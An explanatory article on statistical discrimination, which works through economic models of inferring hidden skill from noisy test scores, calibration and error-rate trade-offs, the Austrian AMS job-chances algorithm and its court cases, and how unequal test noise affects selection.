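# Statistical discrimination in machine learning: inferring hidden traits from observable proxies

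## Hidden traits, observable features and statistical discrimination

Statistical discrimination occurs when decision-makers use group membership to infer a quality they cannot observe, and treat people from different groups differently as a result. Economists have studied it since 1972, mainly in hiring and pay. Employers, lenders and public agencies now do much of this inference with statistical models, which estimate a person's unobserved qualities from features that are easy to collect.

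An employer with one vacancy and several hundred applicants wants someone able and motivated, but will find out whether the new recruit has these traits only after some months of work. For now, it has each applicant's CV, age and aptitude-test score. It also has the same information about people it hired in earlier years, along with a record of how each turned out, such as a supervisor's rating out of five at the end of the first year.

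### Prediction as an average over similar people

Supervised learning, a branch of machine learning, uses past cases with known outcomes to build a rule for predicting the outcomes of new cases. Suppose forty former recruits were in their early twenties, had a business degree and scored between 70 and 79 on the test, and their ratings averaged 3.4. The rule would then predict a rating of 3.4 for the next applicant with those features. In the chapter *Classification* of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan call the ideal version of such a rule a "statistical lookup table". It lists the average outcome among people with each combination of features. In their example, the entry for people who are 1.76 metres tall and weigh 68 kilograms would be the rate of diabetes among people of exactly that height and weight.

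No other guess based on the same features has a smaller average squared error across the forty recruits. But their ratings may have ranged from 1.5 to 5, and an applicant who belongs at the top of that range still gets 3.4, because the three features don't separate the top from the bottom.

In practice nobody can fill in the whole table. Ten features with five possible values each make nearly ten million combinations, and the employer has perhaps a few thousand files. A learning algorithm therefore has to generalise, using data from people who share some of the features or have similar values on them. For an applicant with an unusual history, the prediction may be based largely on people who are only partly similar. The prediction also depends on the population that supplied the files, and a pattern that held among last decade's recruits may not hold among this year's applicants.

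The employer turns a prediction into a decision by setting a cut-off. The best cut-off depends on how bad it is to hire someone unsuitable compared with turning away someone good.

### The trait, the label and the features

The employer cares about a hidden trait, here ability and motivation. The features are what the employer has on file, such as the CV, age and test score. The label is the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict, here the supervisor's rating. (Machine-learning writers sometimes call the model's output a label too, but "prediction" is clearer.) The hidden trait never appears in the data. The model only connects features to labels, and whoever chose the label assumes that it reflects the trait.

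People often make that assumption without noticing. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) argue that researchers and practitioners tend to confuse what they want to measure with the measurement they have, and that mismatches between the two cause many of the harms discussed in the literature on fair algorithms. One of their cases is teacher effectiveness, which many American school districts estimate from changes in pupils' test scores. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) gives an example closer to the employer's problem, a hiring or promotion tool that defines "employee quality" as past salary, and past salary as average pay over the last three years. Under that definition, someone whose previous employers underpaid them counts as a low-quality employee.

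Sometimes the employer has not decided what it wants from a hire. Cowgill and Tucker (2019), in *Economics, Fairness and Algorithmic Bias*, note that performance is fairly easy to define and record in sales, finance and some manual work. For white-collar and creative jobs, it is unclear whether hiring should aim for innovation or efficiency. The two aims may favour different candidates, and more data on the existing label would not settle which to choose.

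A signal is an observable but imperfect indicator of one person's hidden trait. An aptitude score is the standard example. In the model that Aigner and Cain (1977) made standard in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, the score y is the person's true skill q plus random error, and α is the group mean, the average skill among members of a group. A proxy is any observable feature that a decision-maker uses because it correlates with something unobserved, either a trait or membership of a group. A two-year gap in a CV might be a proxy for low motivation or for motherhood, and a model that gives weight to the gap does not distinguish the two.

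A model that works by averaging uses a test score as it uses age or sex, to place a person in a group. Everyone who scored 74 forms a group, and the model bases its prediction for each member on the others' outcomes. This is a problem for the view that using a test score is fair because the score belongs to the individual, while using age or sex is stereotyping because those traits belong to a group. Aigner and Cain raised the problem half a century ago, in reply to a definition of statistical discrimination as judging people by the average of their group and not by their own characteristics. They asked whether a person's age or test score is an "own" characteristic at all, or whether it too refers to the group of people with that age or score.

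The kind of group involved, rather than the arithmetic alone, distinguishes statistical discrimination from other kinds of inference. *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action* (Fang and Moro, 2010) deals mainly with the easily recognisable traits by which societies sort people into races, ethnic groups and genders, but it also allows for groups that people join by choice, such as clubs or speakers of a language.

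### From tastes to missing information

Economists wrote little about discrimination until Gary Becker's 1955 doctoral thesis and the book he made from it, *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957). In his Nobel lecture, *The Economic Way of Looking at Life*, Becker (1992) recalled that economists had assumed employers look only at productivity and customers only at the quality of the goods. He explained discrimination through people's tastes, using discrimination coefficients to represent how race, gender and other personal characteristics influence them. With these he could describe a worker who refuses to serve under a woman even for good pay, or a customer who avoids a Black car salesman.

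Acting on a taste of this kind costs an employer money. The National Science and Technology Medals Foundation quotes Becker's 1993 remark that whenever he passes over a Black applicant for an equally productive white one who costs more, "I'm losing". The main objection to the theory follows from this cost, since unprejudiced employers should make more profit and in time take over the market. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (Onuchic, 2023) credits this objection to the economist Kenneth Arrow and describes a later answer to it. When looking for work takes time, a few prejudiced employers weaken the bargaining position of Black workers everywhere, so even unprejudiced firms can offer them less. Becker thought that workers and customers were more important sources of discrimination than employers, and that competition would remove discrimination by these groups only if enough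 efficient segregated firms could exist.

Edmund Phelps's 1972 article "The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism" describes an employer who dislikes no group and wants only productive workers, but cannot see productivity and has to infer it from each applicant's test score and group. Fang and Moro set out two ways this can lead to different offers for applicants with the same score. In the first, one group has lower average productivity, and the employer, who knows this, expects less of its members than of other applicants with the same score. In the second, the groups have the same average productivity, but the score is a noisier signal for one group, so the employer gives it less weight for members of that group.

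Arrow's version dates from a 1971 conference at Princeton and was published in 1973 in *Discrimination in labor markets*, edited by Ashenfelter and Rees. In his model, the groups start out identical. Employers expect one group to have few skilled workers and treat its members accordingly. Those members then see little return on acquiring skills, so few do, and the employers' expectation comes true.

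Writers often cite Phelps and Arrow together, but Fang and Moro point out that the two proposed different sources of inequality. Phelps's theory takes a difference between groups as given, while in Arrow's the employers' expectations produce the difference. Becker cited both men in his Nobel lecture and described statistical discrimination in general as a matter of self-fulfilling beliefs, which fits Arrow's theory but not Phelps's. Current work treats the two theories separately. *Misperception and informativeness in statistical discrimination* (Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues, 2025) follows Phelps in modelling firms that estimate skill from CVs and test scores, and treats the "bad equilibria" of Arrow's followers as a related but separate literature. It also drops an assumption common to most earlier work, that employers' beliefs about each group are correct.

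If employers could observe productivity directly and for free, Phelps's employer would have no use for group membership and would treat equally productive applicants alike. Becker's employer would still discriminate, because he acts on taste rather than inference.

Economists disagreed from early on about whether Phelps's employer discriminates at all. Aigner and Cain attribute to Phelps the standard of equal pay for equal test scores, and they reject it. They define economic discrimination as unequal pay for equal productivity, and an employer who pays every worker the productivity expected from that worker's score and group does not, on average, underpay either group. Individuals can still be paid more or less than they produce. If a firm pays all college graduates a wage equal to their average output, the better graduates get less than they produce and the weaker ones get more. Aigner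 and Cain regarded such errors within a group as inevitable and as no evidence of discrimination between groups. Later economists have mostly not adopted their narrower use of the word, and now commonly speak of statistical discrimination whenever two people with the same signal fare differently because of their group.

None of these theories explains why race or gender matters rather than some other way of grouping people. Onuchic finds that most of the literature doesn't address this question, and Arrow (1998), in *What Has Economics to Say about Racial Discrimination?*, wondered how much economics could explain about racial discrimination, which also shapes attitudes, marriage and where people live.

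A model that minimises prediction error resembles Phelps's employer. It gives weight to group membership, or to proxies for it, to the extent that this improves the fit to the labels, and not out of dislike for a group. Dislike can still affect its predictions through the labels. If supervisors rated some earlier recruits lower because they disliked them for their race, a model that predicts those ratings accurately will reproduce that bias as if it were a difference in performance.

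### Measuring disparities and explaining them

Computer scientists came to study the same decisions through research on algorithmic fairness, which examines whether a decision procedure has worse results for one group than for another and how to repair it. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (Patty and Penn, 2022) compares this research with the economics literature. If an employer requires one test score of men and another of women, fairness researchers ask how the two cut-offs affect the applicants and which pair of cut-offs would be fair to both groups. Economists ask which pair is best for the employer, what might justify a difference, and how people will respond.

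Patty and Penn illustrate the contrast with traffic cameras in Chicago. ProPublica found that in 2020 the ticketing rate for households in majority-Black postal districts rose to more than three times the rate in majority-white districts, although there is little reason to think the cameras distinguish drivers by race. A fairness researcher would ask whether the city can make its enforcement fairer, while an economist of discrimination would ask why the city chose this form of enforcement and whether its goal was safety or revenue.

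Fairness research usually treats the hidden trait as fixed, so an applicant is either qualified or not, and the procedure is used to predict which. In much of the economics literature, especially the work that follows Arrow, qualification depends partly on effort, and effort depends on how people expect employers to treat them.

A numerical example from Patty and Penn shows what each approach detects. There are 100 men and 100 women, and in each group 50 are qualified and 50 pass a test. Among those who pass, 40 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified. An employer loses twice as much by hiring an unqualified person as it gains by hiring a qualified one, so it is worth hiring only people whose chance of being qualified is at least two in three. That chance is four in five for men who pass and three in five for women who pass, so the employer hires all 50 of these men and none of the women.

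A fairness audit of this employer would find that 80% of qualified men get the job and no qualified women do. The economist's explanation is that the test separates qualified from unqualified women less well than it does men, not that the employer dislikes women or that qualified women are in short supply. Recruiting more women from the same population would therefore not change the result, since each woman who passed would still have a three-in-five chance of being qualified. If the test worked as well for women as it does for men, that chance would rise to four in five, and the same employer, with the same cut-off, would hire 50 women.

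## How a prediction pulls each person towards the group average

In Patty and Penn's example, men and women were equally qualified, but the test worked less well for women. In Phelps's other case, the test works equally well for everyone, but the groups differ in average skill. Even the most accurate estimates will then be lower, on average, for an able person from the lower-skilled group than for an equally able person from the other group. A short derivation shows by how much.

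### The best estimate from a noisy score

In Aigner and Cain's model, a test score y is skill q plus noise u:

y = q + u

The noise, u, is anything other than skill that affects the score, such as lucky guesses or a bad night's sleep. It averages zero and is unrelated to skill, q. Both q and u follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, and α is the group mean of q.

The employer sees only y and wants the estimate of q with the smallest average squared error. With normal distributions, the best estimates lie on a straight line, the regression line of skill on score, which runs through the point where skill and score both equal α. Its slope is the covariance of skill and score divided by the variance of the score. Since noise has no connection with skill, the covariance is simply Var(q), while the variance of the score is Var(q) + Var(u). The slope is therefore

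γ = Var(q) / (Var(q) + Var(u))

This is the reliability of the score, the share of its variation that reflects skill. The best estimate, written q̂, starts at the group mean and moves this fraction of the way towards the person's score. That gives α + γ(y − α), or

q̂ = (1 − γ)α + γy

γ ranges from 0 for a worthless test, which gives everyone the group mean, to 1 for a perfect test, when the group mean has no effect on the prediction. "Shrinkage" is the statistical term for this pull from a person's own score towards the group mean.

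Suppose applicants belong either to a Blue group with a mean skill of 60 or to a Green group with a mean skill of 50, and the employer knows both means. Skill within each group and the noise both have a variance of 100, so γ is 0.5. A Blue applicant who scores 70 gets an estimate of 65, halfway between the score and the Blue mean. A Green applicant with the same score gets 60, and would have to score 80 to get 65.

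The employer adjusts the two scores by different amounts because, on average, half of an applicant's distance from the group mean is luck, which is 5 points for the Blue applicant and 10 for the Green one. Taking every score at face value would give an average squared error of 100, and shrinkage cuts it to 50.

Noise causes the problem here, rather than a test that is consistently unfair to one group. If the test understated every Green score by four points, an employer who knew this could add them back, as Aigner and Cain note, but nobody can correct a single score for luck, because the size of that error is unknown.

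### Errors at a given level of skill

Applicants know the process from the other side. A person has some level of skill, and the employer's estimate depends on how the test goes. Because noise averages zero, people of skill q score q on average, so their average estimate is

(1 − γ)α + γq

Subtracting their true skill gives the expected error:

(1 − γ)(α − q)

This error averages zero over the whole group, because q averages α. But it is systematic for anyone away from the group mean, and it grows with the person's distance from that mean and with the share of the score's variation that is noise.

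The table gives the average estimate at five levels of skill, with the expected error in brackets.

| True skill | Average estimate, Blue | Average estimate, Green |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50 (+10) | 45 (+5) |
| 50 | 55 (+5) | 50 (0) |
| 60 | 60 (0) | 55 (−5) |
| 70 | 65 (−5) | 60 (−10) |
| 80 | 70 (−10) | 65 (−15) |

A person with a skill of 70 gets an average estimate of 65 in the Blue group and 60 in the Green group. Without any test, the estimates would be 60 and 50, so the test halves both errors and the gap between the two estimates.

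Individual results vary around these averages. A Blue applicant of skill 70 has to score 80 to get an estimate of 70, and has about a 16% chance of scoring at least that high. An equally skilled Green applicant has to score 90, and has about a 2% chance of doing so.

People below their group's mean get estimates that are too high on average. At a skill of 40, the estimates are too high by 10 points for Blue applicants and 5 for Green applicants. At every level of skill, a Green applicant's average estimate is 5 points lower than an equally skilled Blue applicant's. In general, the gap is (1 − γ) times the difference between the group means. It is the same at every skill level here because the score is equally reliable for both groups. Aigner and Cain doubted that this would be common, since whatever lowers one group's average skill, such as worse schooling, may well change the spread of its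 skills too.

### Why calibration does not remove the error

The employer's estimates are calibrated within each group. Applicants with an estimate of 65 have an average skill of 65, whether they are Blue or Green, and the same holds for every other estimate. If the employer compared its estimates with later performance in this way, it would find nothing wrong.

This is compatible with the errors in the table because the two calculations average over different people. Blue applicants who score 80 get an estimate of 70, which is also their average skill. Some of them have a skill of 80 or more, but skill near 60 is much more common in the Blue group than skill near 100, so more of them had good luck than bad. Blue applicants whose skill is 70 get an average estimate of 65, because although some scored 80 and got an accurate estimate, as many scored 60 or below and got an estimate of 60 or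 less.

Taking scores at face value would remove the average error at each level of skill, since people of skill 70 score 70 on average in both groups. But the estimates would no longer be calibrated, because Blue applicants rated at 80 would have an average skill of 70. Only an estimate that is always exactly right can be both calibrated and right on average at each level of skill. If an estimate q̂ of skill q is calibrated, the average of qq̂ equals the average of q̂². If it is also right on average at each level of skill, the average of qq̂ equals the average of q². The average squared error, which is the average of q² − 2qq̂ + q̂², is then zero.

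Shrinkage also makes the groups look more different than they are, because their estimates overlap less than their actual skills do. Within each group, the estimates have a standard deviation of about 7, compared with 10 for actual skill, but the group averages stay 10 points apart. The smaller overlap matters once the employer sets a cut-off.

### Cut-offs and unequal error rates

Suppose an applicant is qualified if their skill is at least 60, and the employer hires everyone whose estimated skill is at least 60. Half of Blue applicants and 16% of Green applicants are qualified. To be hired, a Blue applicant needs a score of 60 and a Green applicant needs 70. The normal distributions assumed above give the following results.

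| | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants who are qualified | 50% | 16% |
| Share of all applicants the employer hires | 50% | 8% |
| Share of qualified applicants it hires | 75% | 33% |
| Share of unqualified applicants it hires | 25% | 3% |
| Share of its hires who are qualified | 75% | 66% |

The employer rejects a quarter of the qualified Blue applicants and two-thirds of the qualified Green ones, even though its estimates are calibrated and it uses the same cut-off for both groups. Unqualified Blue applicants also have an advantage, since the employer hires a quarter of them and only 3% of unqualified Green applicants.

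In machine learning, this problem became prominent through COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The dispute began in 2016 with a finding that the score wrongly marked Black defendants as future offenders more often than white ones, and wrongly marked white defendants as low-risk more often than Black ones (Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues, 2025, *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*). The developer replied that a high score predicted reoffending equally well for both groups. Two mathematical results then showed that both claims could be true.

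Alexandra Chouldechova's *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) deals with yes-or-no predictions. Let p be the share of a group that is qualified, and let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of accepted people who are qualified. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unqualified people whom the employer accepts, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of qualified people whom it rejects. These quantities always satisfy

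FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If predictions have the same positive predictive value in two groups but the trait is more common in one, the false positive rate and the false negative rate cannot both be equal across the groups unless the predictions are perfect.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), extends the conflict to scores that express a probability. Let a be the average score of unqualified people and b the average score of qualified people. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to p, the share of the group who are qualified, so p = pb + (1 − p)a. Suppose a and b are the same in both groups, so that equally qualified people get the same score on average. The equation can hold for two different values of p only if a is 0 and b is 1, which means perfect prediction.

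So when groups have different base rates (the share of people who are qualified), unequal error rates do not by themselves show that someone built the model badly or used biased data. Calibration also does not show that equally qualified people have an equal chance, and in the Blue and Green example they don't.

### Three definitions of discrimination

Whether the employer in this example discriminates depends on which people one compares. Onuchic defines discrimination as treating ostensibly equal people differently because of their observable identities. Onuchic adds that one often has to specify in what way they are equal, and whether their treatment should match in each case or only on average. Economists have used three standards, which are easiest to compare if the employer pays each worker their estimated productivity.

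Under an equal-score standard, workers with the same score should get the same pay. The employer discriminates by this standard, because a score of 70 earns a Blue worker 65 and a Green worker 60. Under an equal-ability standard, workers with the same true skill should get the same pay on average. The employer discriminates by this standard too, because workers of skill 70 earn an average of 65 if they are Blue and 60 if they are Green. Under a group-average standard, each group's average pay should be proportional to its average productivity. The employer does not discriminate by this standard, because Blue workers produce and earn 60 on average, and Green workers produce and earn 50.

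Aigner and Cain reject the equal-score standard because, they argue, a score matters only as evidence of productivity. Blue workers who score 70 produce 65 on average, and Green workers with that score produce 60. In their view, an employer who paid them all the same would discriminate against the Blue group. They accept that the lower Green average may itself result from discrimination, for example in schooling, but say that this discrimination happens before people enter the labour market. On this view, an employer who takes the lower average into account when setting pay is doing the same kind of thing as one who pays less to workers with less experience.

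They do not dismiss the equal-ability standard in the same way, and it fits their article's opening definition of discrimination as different pay for workers of the same ability. Near the end, they concede that in Phelps's case a Black worker is paid less than a white worker at every level of ability. They call this an apparent paradox, attribute it to the employer's imperfect information, and describe the inequality as "profoundly disturbing". But they still judge the case by group averages and conclude that it is not economic discrimination.

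Green workers' average pay matches their average productivity because the underpayment of able workers cancels out the overpayment of less able ones, but overpaying someone else does not compensate the able worker. By the definition at the start of Aigner and Cain's article, Phelps's employer does discriminate, and that result disappears only when the article switches to comparing group averages. Aigner and Cain add that the law need not follow the economic definition, and that paying people their expected productivity is not necessarily good social policy.

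The three standards would agree if the employer paid each worker their score. Workers with equal scores would get equal pay, equally skilled workers would get the same pay on average, and each group's average pay would match its average productivity. But the employer would pay 80 to every worker who scored 80, even though Blue workers with that score produce 70 on average and Green workers produce 65. The standards conflict because the employer wants the most accurate estimate for each worker.

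Aigner and Cain are somewhat reassured that employers learn more about their workers over time, which raises γ. The average of four tests with independent errors has a reliability of 0.8, so workers of skill 70 would get average estimates of 68 in the Blue group and 66 in the Green group. The gap would fall from 5 points to 2. This helps people who already have the job but does little for a qualified Green applicant whom the employer turned away after the first test.

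### The Austrian job-chances model

In most commercial systems, outsiders cannot see how much weight group membership has. The Austrian public employment service (AMS) published an example of these weights. From 2016 it developed AMAS, a system to predict which jobseekers would find work. *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter, 2018), from the research company that built the system, documents the method.

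The system sorted jobseekers into three groups. People in the high-chance group had a predicted probability above 66% of getting at least 90 days of unsubsidised work within seven months. Those in the low-chance group had a predicted probability below 25% of getting at least 180 days within two years. Everyone else was in the middle group, which would get the most support. According to *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter and colleagues, 2020), the AMS justified this by saying that, in its experience, expensive programmes did little to improve the chances of people in the other two groups.

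The published equation is a logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each characteristic and converts the total into a probability. It covers the seven-month prediction for people with complete employment records at the start of a spell of unemployment. These are some of its weights:

| Characteristic | Weight |
|---|---|
| Starting value | +0.10 |
| Woman | −0.14 |
| Aged 30 to 49 | −0.13 |
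| Aged 50 or over | −0.70 |
| Care responsibilities | −0.15 |
| Health impairment | −0.67 |
| Citizen of another EU country | +0.16 |
| Citizen of a non-EU country | −0.05 |
| Apprenticeship or vocational school | +0.28 |
| In work for less than 75% of the preceding four years or so | −0.74 |

The starting value is for an Austrian man under 30 with no more than compulsory schooling, a steady record of service work, no earlier unemployment in the past four years and a home in a district with a good labour market. His predicted chance is 52%. For a woman with the same record it is 49%, and for a man of 50 or over it is 35%. The weight for care responsibilities applied only to women. Allhutter and colleagues report that the head of the AMS said this was because such responsibilities had a minimal effect on men's chances in the data.

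The weight for women plays the same role as the group mean in Phelps's formula. If the employer in the earlier example regressed skill on score and group, the Green group would get a weight of −5, which is (1 − γ)(50 − 60). Such a weight measures what group membership adds to the prediction once the other inputs are known. But the Austrian model predicts employment, not skill, so a negative weight for women or for people over 50 could come from employers' prejudice. The AMS defended the weights as a realistic picture of the "harsh reality" of the labour market.

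A weight of −0.14 is small, but it can move someone across a cut-off. Suppose the man in the starting example had one short earlier spell of unemployment and took part in no AMS programme. The equation adds 0.65 for this, perhaps because people in seasonal work register often and go back to work quickly. His predicted chance is then 68%, which puts him in the high-chance group. A woman with the same record has a predicted chance of 65%, which puts her in the middle group. The lower prediction would bring her more support, but a lower prediction does harm when it moves someone into the low-chance group.

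The deployed system looked up each person's chance in a table of 81,000 combinations of characteristics rather than running this equation directly, so nothing else about the person affected the result. Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), a ruling by Austria's highest administrative court, lists motivation, the ability to help oneself, addiction, debts and housing among the things the system left out.

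Holl and colleagues checked the predictions against what later happened. Of about 440,000 cases with complete records, the model placed 32% in the high-chance group at the start of the spell, and 80% of these people found the required 90 days of work. It placed 4% in the low-chance group, and about 85% of these predictions were correct. In the high-chance group, the share who found the required work was 80% for both men and women, but the model placed 39% of men and only 21% of women in that group.

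Allhutter and colleagues object that these hit rates leave out everyone who would have found work but whom the model put in another group. The figures do not give the false negative rate for either sex, but they show that men and women cannot have had the same error rates. Correct high-chance predictions made up 31.2% of all men's cases and 16.8% of women's, and incorrect ones made up 7.8% and 4.2%. In both comparisons, the men's figure is 1.86 times the women's. The model could have recognised successful men and women equally often only if men found work 1.86 times as often as women. It could have made false high-chance predictions equally often among the unsuccessful only if men also failed to find work 1.86 times as often, and both conditions cannot hold. If men found work at least as often as women, a man who was going to stay unemployed was at least about 1.86 times as likely as such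 a woman to be put in the high-chance group and lose priority for support.

Of these checks, only the one by Achterhold and colleagues used independent data. They rebuilt the separate AMS model for young adults from its published weights and applied it to a survey of 678 jobseekers under 25 in Vienna, keeping 30% of the sample for the evaluation. The model put about a third of them in the wrong group. Only half of the people it placed in the high-chance group found work, compared with 73% in the official documentation, and it left 85% of those who found work out of that group.

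This model gave women a positive weight. In the evaluation data, young women were 9 percentage points more likely than young men to find work, but the model was 19 points more likely to place them in the high-chance group. Among people who did not find work, women were also 19 points more likely than men to get a high-chance prediction, and so to go without support they needed. The exact figures are uncertain because the evaluation sample was only about 200 people and the published weights are a simplified version of the real system. But the direction of the harm was the reverse of what critics of the main model's negative weight for women had feared.

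Even with an accurate prediction of someone's job chances, the AMS would not have known whom to help. *Algorithmic Profiling*, an evaluation from the Austrian research institute WIFO, found no systematic evidence that programmes work less well for people with low predicted chances than for those with medium ones. Moving money from the low group to the middle group would therefore not have brought the efficiency gains the AMS expected.

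The AMS relied on its advisers to adjust the predictions for motivation and other information they left out. Whether advisers would do so became the main issue in a long legal dispute. In August 2020 the Austrian data protection authority banned the system from 1 January 2021, when its use was to become compulsory, unless the AMS had a proper legal basis by then. The authority also argued that the system amounted to automated decision-making, which EU data protection law restricts. The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban in December 2020, but the Supreme Administrative Court annulled that judgment three years later.

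On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again decided for the AMS. It held that the advisers had a real part in the decision, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*. They interviewed each jobseeker first and could overrule the prediction, and the software could not reverse their correction. The data protection authority had cited expert reports that people tend to adopt what an algorithm recommends. Allhutter and colleagues cite research that supports this concern, showing that advisers in Poland hardly ever changed the classifications of a similar system. The Austrian ruling concerned data protection and did not settle whether a negative weight for women or older people is unlawful discrimination.

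Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) describes the ruling as supporting the system's continued use, and notes that the authority could still bring an extraordinary appeal. But the system no longer existed by then, because the AMS had deleted its data and the work based on them in autumn 2020, according to its head, Johannes Kopf, in The International's *AMS Wins Legal Battle Over Scrapped Job-Matching Tool*. Kopf put the loss at about €2.5 million and said the AMS would not revive the project, because such a system would now probably use AI instead of regression.

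## When the evidence is less reliable for one group than another

Blue and Green applicants differed in average skill, but the test was equally reliable for both. Two groups can also be equally skilled while the evidence about one is less reliable. A lender knows more about someone with twenty years of loans on file than about someone with one new credit card. An admissions office can judge a transcript more accurately when the office has dealt with the school for years.

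Suppose skill has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 in both groups. The noise in the test score has a standard deviation of 5 for the low-noise group and 15 for the high-noise group. The reliability of the score, γ, is then 100/(100 + 25), or 0.8, for the low-noise group and 100/(100 + 225), or about 0.31, for the high-noise group. An employer who knows this estimates a low-noise applicant's skill by moving four-fifths of the way from 50 to the applicant's score, but moves less than a third of the way for a high-noise applicant.

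| True skill | Average estimate, low-noise group | Average estimate, high-noise group |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 34 | 44 |
| 40 | 42 | 47 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 58 | 53 |
| 70 | 66 | 56 |

Estimates for the high-noise group are closer to the mean, with a standard deviation of 5.5 compared with 8.9 for the low-noise group. The employer underrates people with a skill of 70 by an average of 14 points in the high-noise group and 4 points in the low-noise group. It overrates people with a skill of 30 by the same amounts. These errors cancel out within each group, so the average estimate is 50 in both. If the employer hired everyone and paid each person their estimated skill, the two groups would have the same average pay, and the employer would not be discriminating by Aigner and Cain's group-average standard.

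### Hiring above a cut-off

In both groups, 16% of people have a skill of at least 60. If the employer hires only applicants whose estimated skill is at least 60, it hires about 13% of the low-noise group and 4% of the high-noise group. To reach that estimate, an applicant needs a score of 62.5 in the low-noise group and 82.5 in the high-noise group. Someone with a skill of 70 has a 93% chance of scoring high enough in the low-noise group and a 20% chance in the high-noise group.

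A low bar has the opposite effect. If the employer accepts any estimate of at least 40, it hires about 87% of the low-noise group and 96% of the high-noise group, because few high-noise estimates fall that far below the mean. Someone with a skill of 30 now has an 80% chance of being hired in the high-noise group and a 7% chance in the low-noise group. So noisy evidence reduces a group's share of places when the bar is above the group's mean, as it usually is for selective universities and sought-after jobs, and increases that share when the bar is below it.

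Aigner and Cain describe an extreme case, which they trace to the psychologist R. L. Thorndike. A test measures white applicants' skill perfectly but is useless for Black applicants, although the two groups are equally skilled. Employers hire only people whose expected skill is above the overall average, perhaps because the legal minimum wage equals what an average worker produces. They hire half of the white applicants but no Black applicants, because every Black applicant's expected skill equals the average. Aigner and Cain thought this model applied better to college admissions than to most jobs, but saw a use for it in labour markets where wages cannot adjust.

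A less reliable test can also reduce a group's pay when both groups pass at the same rate. In their 1978 article *Biased Screening and Discrimination in the Labor Market*, Borjas and Goldberg imagine four white and four Black applicants. In each group, two are qualified and two pass the test. Both white applicants who pass are qualified, but only one of the two Black applicants who pass is. Employers cannot tell which one, so the expected productivity of a Black worker who passes is lower, and competitive employers pay both of them less.

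Borjas and Goldberg distinguish this from a test that is too strict for one group. Suppose three of the four white applicants pass, including one who is unqualified, but only one of the four Black applicants passes, and that applicant is qualified. The Black worker the firm hires is now more productive than the average white hire. But the firm has to pay for four tests to find one Black worker, while the same number finds three white workers, and this cost reduces the wage it can offer. The net effect on pay depends on how expensive the test is.

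### Ranking people by their raw scores

The employer in these examples adjusts each score for its reliability. Many employers don't, either because they have never measured reliability by group or because they want to treat everyone's score alike. If the employer instead hires everyone who scores at least 60, it takes about 19% of the low-noise group and 29% of the high-noise group, so the group that lost out under the adjusted estimates now gets more of the places.

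The high-noise group's scores are more spread out, so more of them are very high, but a larger part of each high score is luck. Among the people this employer hires, average skill is 63 in the low-noise group and 57 in the high-noise group. The high-noise group's extra places go to its less skilled members. Someone with a skill of 50 has a 25% chance of being hired in that group, compared with 2% in the low-noise group, while someone with a skill of 70 has a 75% chance, compared with 98%.

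*On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) proves that this reversal holds generally when skill and noise are normally distributed, the groups are equally skilled and the employer has a fixed number of places. When there are places for fewer than half of all applicants, a "group-oblivious" employer, who ranks everyone by raw score, selects a larger share of the high-noise group, while an employer who makes the best use of the scores selects a larger share of the low-noise group. When there are places for more than half, each employer selects a larger share of the other group instead.

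Emelianov and colleagues' main theorem concerns demographic parity, which requires the employer to select the same share of each group. They show that this rule raises the average quality of those selected, compared with ranking by raw score, unless there are places for exactly half of the applicants, although people often assume it lowers quality. The example above shows why quality rises. If the two groups are the same size, a raw-score bar of 60 selects 24% of all applicants, but the employer could fill the same number of places in other ways.

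| Whom the employer selects | Share of low-noise group | Share of high-noise group | Average skill of those selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The highest raw scores | 19% | 29% | 59.0 |
| The best 24% of each group | 24% | 24% | 59.4 |
| The highest estimates | 29% | 19% | 59.6 |

Average skill is highest when the employer takes 19% of the high-noise group, and it falls steadily as the share moves away from that in either direction. An employer who ranks by raw score takes too many people from this group, so switching to equal shares would raise average skill. An employer who already adjusts for reliability would lower average skill by switching. The theorem therefore supports parity only when the employer ignores differences in reliability.

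Emelianov and colleagues also tested cases that their proof does not cover. When they simulated quality with a Pareto distribution, in which a few people are far better than everyone else, parity raised the average quality of those selected by up to 40% and never lowered it by more than 0.1%. They then took the marks of about 385,000 candidates in India's 2009 entrance exam for its elite engineering institutes, treated each mark as the candidate's true quality and added noise, with more for women than for men. When there were few places, parity improved the selection by up to about 30% if women's scores were very noisy, but made it about 2% worse if the noise was similar for both sexes, because more men had high marks. Since the researchers added the noise themselves, the experiment is not evidence that exams measure women less reliably.

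Many employers first shortlist applicants and then examine them more closely. In the same article, parity at the shortlist stage improves the final selection if the shortlist is slightly longer than the number of places, or if it includes more than half of all applicants. Between these lengths, parity can make the final selection worse, though by no more than 2% in the simulations. It can also leave the groups more unequal in the final selection than ranking by raw score would.

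All these results take people's skills as given. *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates* (Emelianov, Gast and Loiseau, 2022) lets candidates raise their expected quality through effort, and assumes an employer who adjusts for reliability. If the reward for being selected is large and effort is equally hard for everyone, candidates with noisier scores work harder and the group with less noisy scores ends up under-represented. If effort is harder for one group, for example because its members cannot afford preparatory courses, that group is under-represented no matter how noisy its scores are. Which group loses from unequal noise therefore depends on how high the bar is, whether the employer adjusts the scores and how candidates respond.

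### When average pay differs

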